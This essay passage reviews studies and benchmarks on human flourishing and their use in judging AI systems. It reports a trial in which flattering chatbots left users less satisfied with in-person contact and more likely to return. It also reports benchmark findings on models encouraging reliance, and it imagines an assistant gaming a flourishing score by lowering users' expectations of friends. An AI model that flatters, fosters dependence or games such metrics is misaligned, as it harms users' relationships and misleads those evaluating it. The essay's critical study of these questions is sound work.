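Their most worrying result is that young adults are flourishing less than older people. Averaged across countries, flourishing is flat at about 7.0 from ages 18 to 49, then rises to 7.36 among people aged 80 or older. Earlier research, mostly on life satisfaction, had found a U shape, with the young and the old doing better than the middle-aged. The pattern varies by country. It is still somewhat U-shaped in India, Egypt, Kenya and Japan, while in Poland and Tanzania flourishing mostly falls with age. A single wave of data can't show whether today's young adults will do better as they get older or whether their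 generation will stay behind.

Retired people averaged 7.32, slightly more than employees at 7.20, while people looking for work averaged 6.51. This fits the suspicion that being out of work hurts people most when they want a job and others around them have one. It doesn't prove it, because the groups differ in much besides work, and the gap between employed and unemployed people ranged from 1.5 points in the United States to almost nothing in Kenya.

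The study is also somewhat relevant to Pope Leo's claim that people often flourish through their limits. Adults who reported abuse in childhood scored about a third of a point lower than others with similar backgrounds, yet they were more likely to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers. Hardship may make some people more generous while leaving them worse off overall.

### Comparing countries

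| Country | Average, all 12 questions | Average without the money questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 8.10 | 8.47 |
| Israel | 7.87 | 8.00 |
| Philippines | 7.71 | 8.11 |
| Mexico | 7.64 | 8.19 |
| United States | 7.11 | 7.18 |
| Sweden | 7.10 | 7.04 |
| United Kingdom | 6.79 | 6.88 |
| Turkey | 6.32 | 6.59 |
| Japan | 5.89 | 5.93 |

VanderWeele and colleagues warn that the averages are not "rankings". Translators may not find exact equivalents for words like "purpose", people in different cultures may use a ten-point scale differently, and some people answered by telephone and others online. The order also depends on the philosophical choice of whether to count money as part of flourishing. Sweden drops from thirteenth to eighteenth when money is left out.

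Low scores, such as Japan's, are hard to interpret. One possible explanation is that Japanese people prefer the middle of any scale, but this is less likely to be the full explanation because the researchers found the same pattern on questions with only two possible answers. Other explanations remain possible, such as a habit of speaking modestly about oneself. Comparisons within a country are safer because people there are more likely to understand the questions in the same way.

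People in richer countries tend to report less meaning in their lives. The researchers suggest that the decline of religion in rich countries may explain much of this pattern, and they do not conclude that wealth destroys meaning. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that people would find their lives meaningful just because AI had made everyone rich.

Later waves should help to separate causes from coincidences, if enough people keep answering. In *Cohort update*, Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) report that mainland China has joined the study, bringing the first-wave total to 207,919 people, of whom 62.0% answered the second wave and 53.6% the third. The third-wave figure was 85.3% in China but only 12.9% in Hong Kong. The researchers may add questions about digital well-being, which would make the study more useful for judging AI.

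### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

A survey of people takes years, whereas developers release new models every few months. In July 2025 Gloo, an American technology company that works with churches, published a quicker test that examines the models instead. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) adds faith and spirituality as a seventh domain to VanderWeele's six. VanderWeele regards a religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

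The first version had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had a right answer and came from sources such as professional exams and standard AI tests. The rest asked for advice, such as how to tell if you are isolating yourself too much. Another language model, prompted to act as an expert in the relevant dimension, marked the advice by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the user could act on it. Judges for the other dimensions also marked the same answer wherever they considered it relevant. For example, an answer about retirement savings that suggested talking to one's family would also get a mark for relationships.

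Each dimension therefore has three scores: for facts, for advice, and for relevant remarks in answers to other questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, and then combines the seven dimensions in the same way. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models in the first test, scored 87 for character, 79 for relationships, 43 for faith, 88 for finances, 68 for happiness, 66 for meaning and 83 for health:

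(87 × 79 × 43 × 88 × 68 × 66 × 83)^(1/7) ≈ 72

Hilliard and colleagues chose this method so that a model's strengths would not mask a weakness. It made little difference here, because an ordinary average would have given 73. The choice of dimensions mattered more, since o3 would have scored 78 without the faith dimension. No model reached the overall target of 90, which the team admits is somewhat arbitrary. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

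Some of the scores also seem to measure the wrong thing. On the factual questions about character, a model had to choose from four options to show which of two short scenarios described something clearly wrong. Guessing would score about 25%, but GPT-4o mini scored 6%, even though its advice on character scored 85%. The low score seems to reflect trouble with the answer format more than bad character. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges, so it marked its own answers as well as those of competing models.

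Gloo published newer results in April 2026, after cutting its question set to 807 because a panel of experts had found the original unbalanced. Of these questions, 57% call for judgement. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from December 2025 twice on the questions, once by general standards and once by Christian ones. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian standards, and scores for faith were 31 points lower.

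The team attributes the drop to "Procedural Secularism", its term for models' tendency to avoid religious commitments and fall back on personal choice and therapeutic language. A secular reader could reply that a model should do this when it talks to strangers of every faith. Either way, the experiment shows that a benchmark score depends heavily on whose idea of flourishing the judges apply.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test, and it is broader. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations in which another AI played a teenager or an adult. Such conversations can reveal habits that a single answer would not, such as repeatedly encouraging someone to depend on the model. The models did what experts considered good for the user in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but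 avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for harm. The simulated users put pressure on the models, so this does not mean that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful. An AI judge scored the models' behaviour, and human experts agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

### Whether good advice helps the people who get it

Suppose a model gives a lonely man excellent advice about making friends. For him to benefit, he still has to follow it, it has to work in his town, and his evenings talking to the model must not replace evenings he would have spent with people. The benchmarks cover only the advice, and Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a study following users over time could show whether they flourish.

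A few trials have begun to do this. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested personal advice from GPT-4o in a trial of 2,302 people. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with the model for twenty minutes said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, however, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with it about hobbies. The benefits of good advice may take longer to appear, but the result is a reason not to judge a model by how willingly people follow its advice.

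In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks, such as by text or voice. People who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier at the end, but loneliness may also lead people to use it more. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show how chatbots affect people overall.

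They also describe a three-week trial by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues of chatbots that flattered users to different degrees. People given the more flattering chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and more likely to return to the chatbot. This is the most troubling of the three results, because a user might enjoy every conversation and give the chatbot the highest rating while her friendships got worse.

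None of these trials lasted long enough to show much about a whole life. A longer project at the University of Toronto and Purdue University, the $3.6 million Florea AI, is developing ways to measure how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing*.

### "Flourishing Considerations for AI"

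People have to decide what to build and use even without long trials. *Flourishing Considerations for AI* (VanderWeele and Teubner, 2026) offers guidance under five headings: what models output, how companies design products, how people use them, how AI affects human knowledge, and how it affects the person.

The paper's more modest advice is that models should cite their sources and often send people back to friends, teachers or clergy, and that users should ask themselves what else they could be doing with their time. It goes much further in proposing that an institution might require its staff to show they can do a task unaided before using AI for it, and that companies should stop making most or all chatbots designed for companionship. The evidence for stopping production of companion chatbots is still thin, as the paper's own call for trials of them suggests. VanderWeele discloses that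 he has received consulting fees from Gloo, whose benchmark is based on his work.

The paper's main argument is that AI's benefits are mostly instrumental, while many of its threats concern things that are good in themselves. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the benefits can also serve things that are good in themselves. An AI that helps cure a disease is a means to health, which VanderWeele counts as an end, just as a companion chatbot that keeps someone from her friends harms friendship. The better argument is that reasoning, creating and loving are parts of a good life only for those who do them, so people who hand these activities over to AI lose them. That is a good reason to keep doing these things, but not to refuse AI's help with everything else.

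### What developers say they want for users

Developers now recognise in their rules for their models that what a user wants at the moment may not be good for her in the long run. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Under the constitution, Claude should not flatter people or try to make them use it compulsively. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can give a programmer working code without teaching her how to write it, unless she has said she wants to learn. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it and also care whether she has people to turn to. Claude should also avoid being paternalistic or moralising.

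In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI also tells models not to flatter users. In October 2025 the company added that models should support people's ties to others and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are mostly about being helpful and avoiding harmful output, and less about what happens to a user over the years.

These documents state developers' aims, but trials would be needed to show whether users' lives go better. Anthropic's appeal to reflection is close to Sumner's theory and open to the same worry that approval can be manufactured. Companies also earn more when people use their products more, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly for reliance that users would regret.

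In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that every major provider offer an optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next answer. Making the mode optional respects users' freedom, but the people who most need an honest adviser may be the least likely to ask for one.

### Return on Flourishing

Companies and governments usually judge an AI system by what it earns or saves. Ruan and colleagues propose that they also calculate its Return on Flourishing, the change in flourishing divided by the resources that produced it:

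RoF = ΔF / C

Here F is a weighted sum of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. The change has to be measured against what would have happened otherwise, for example by comparing offices that adopt a system early with those that adopt it later. According to Teubner's *AI and Flourishing Initiative*, Ruan also leads risk economics at Alphabet-Google.

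A hypothetical company with 2,000 workers is choosing between two ways of introducing AI. The invented figures below give the average change per worker on a ten-point scale, with equal weight for each dimension.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emotional | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Financial | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Relational | −0.6 | 0 |
| Spiritual | −0.3 | 0 |
| Planetary | 0 | 0 |
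| Weighted change per worker | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Total for 2,000 workers | 300 points | 300 points |
| Cost | $3 million | $4 million |
| Return per $1 million | 100 points | 75 points |

Plan A has the higher return but leaves people lonelier. The formula does not determine which weights are right. If relationships counted twice as much as each other dimension, Plan A's return would fall to about 29 points per $1 million and Plan B's only to about 64, so the company would choose Plan B.

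Ruan and colleagues account for this by requiring more than a good total score. They say a company should expand a system only if no dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no group of people suffers an unacceptable loss, the result holds under other reasonable weights and assumptions, and no feasible alternative does better. If workers' relational well-being started at 7.0 and the minimum was 6.5, Plan A would fail because it would lower their score to 6.4. In a hypothetical case from Ruan and colleagues, output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the company must still redesign the system because its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning.

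These safeguards provide most of the proposal's practical value, and a company could apply them without calculating any ratio. Dividing by cost can even mislead, since a $50 poster that cheers people up slightly could have a higher return than a hospital. The proposal also gives mixed guidance on how to use F. It includes a formula for building flourishing into the goals of AI systems, giving it more weight as society grows richer, but says that nobody should yet use Return on Flourishing as a ready-made goal for an AI.

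### When the measure becomes a target

That caution is wise, because people and machines that aim at a measure often raise it without improving what it was meant to track. Economists call this Goodhart's law. A developer that trained a model to do well on Gloo's benchmark might get one that mentioned family or prayer in every answer about pensions. An assistant rewarded when its users score higher on VanderWeele's questions could do more harm, by persuading them to expect less of their friends.

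Defenders can reply that if no one measures flourishing, companies will keep aiming at engagement and revenue, which are even worse guides. Using several measures makes cheating harder, particularly if researchers keep some of them secret from developers and check them against how people are doing years later. But this works better for judging a system than for training one, because a capable AI trained to raise a score will find gaps in it that its designers missed.

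Ruan and colleagues consider surveys too slow for companies and want to supplement them with data already available, such as sickness absence and use of mental-health services. These figures can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. Visits to a counsellor may rise because more workers are in distress or because the company has hired a counsellor.

### Whether the questions still fit people who have changed

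Adaptive preferences can raise scores on VanderWeele's questions, since someone who comes to want less from her relationships may rate them closer to what she would want. But adaptation is far from complete, since unemployed people still score much lower than people with jobs. Researchers can also combine the survey with facts that do not depend on anyone's expectations, such as how often people see their friends, and ask respondents whether they have had the chance to live differently.

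Altering people's minds creates a harder problem. If a treatment steadied everyone's moods, a man who took it might rate his happiness 9 on a day when he would once have rated it 6. He might be happier, or he might have lost the low moods that used to help him notice when something was wrong. The scale also stops at 10, so it could not measure the feelings Bostrom hopes for, which would be far better than any people have now.

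Survey researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales. They ask everyone to rate the life of the same imaginary person, then use the answers to adjust people's ratings of their own lives. This method could also show whether enhanced and unenhanced people mean the same thing by a rating of 7, but not whether both groups are right about what is worth having.

### The three test futures

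These measures suit the supported future best, since its people are much like those who answer the surveys now. Even there, the two questions about money would lose their use if AIs provide for everyone, because nearly everybody would give the best answers. That would raise an average of 7 on the other ten questions to 7.5 across all twelve. None of the twelve is about whether a person has a say in how her society runs, so the woman could score very highly without anyone noticing what Nussbaum would say she lacks. The Global Flourishing Study does ask people separately about their political voice, and researchers would learn more from those answers than from her total score. They could also use tests like ImpactBench on the AIs that advise her.

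People in the ageless future could answer the questions too, but comparing their answers with ours would be risky. For example, a man with centuries ahead of him who says he can give up happiness now for more later may be giving up very little. If some people in that society refused the enhancements, the most useful comparison would be between them and the people who took them.

The measures cannot assess a future in which AI successors have replaced humans. An AI could answer all twelve questions, but rating its happiness at 9 would not show that it felt anything. Benchmarks that rate advice to human beings would not apply, because there would be no human beings to advise. If Return on Flourishing counted only people, its total would be zero whether the successors were blissful, miserable or unconscious.
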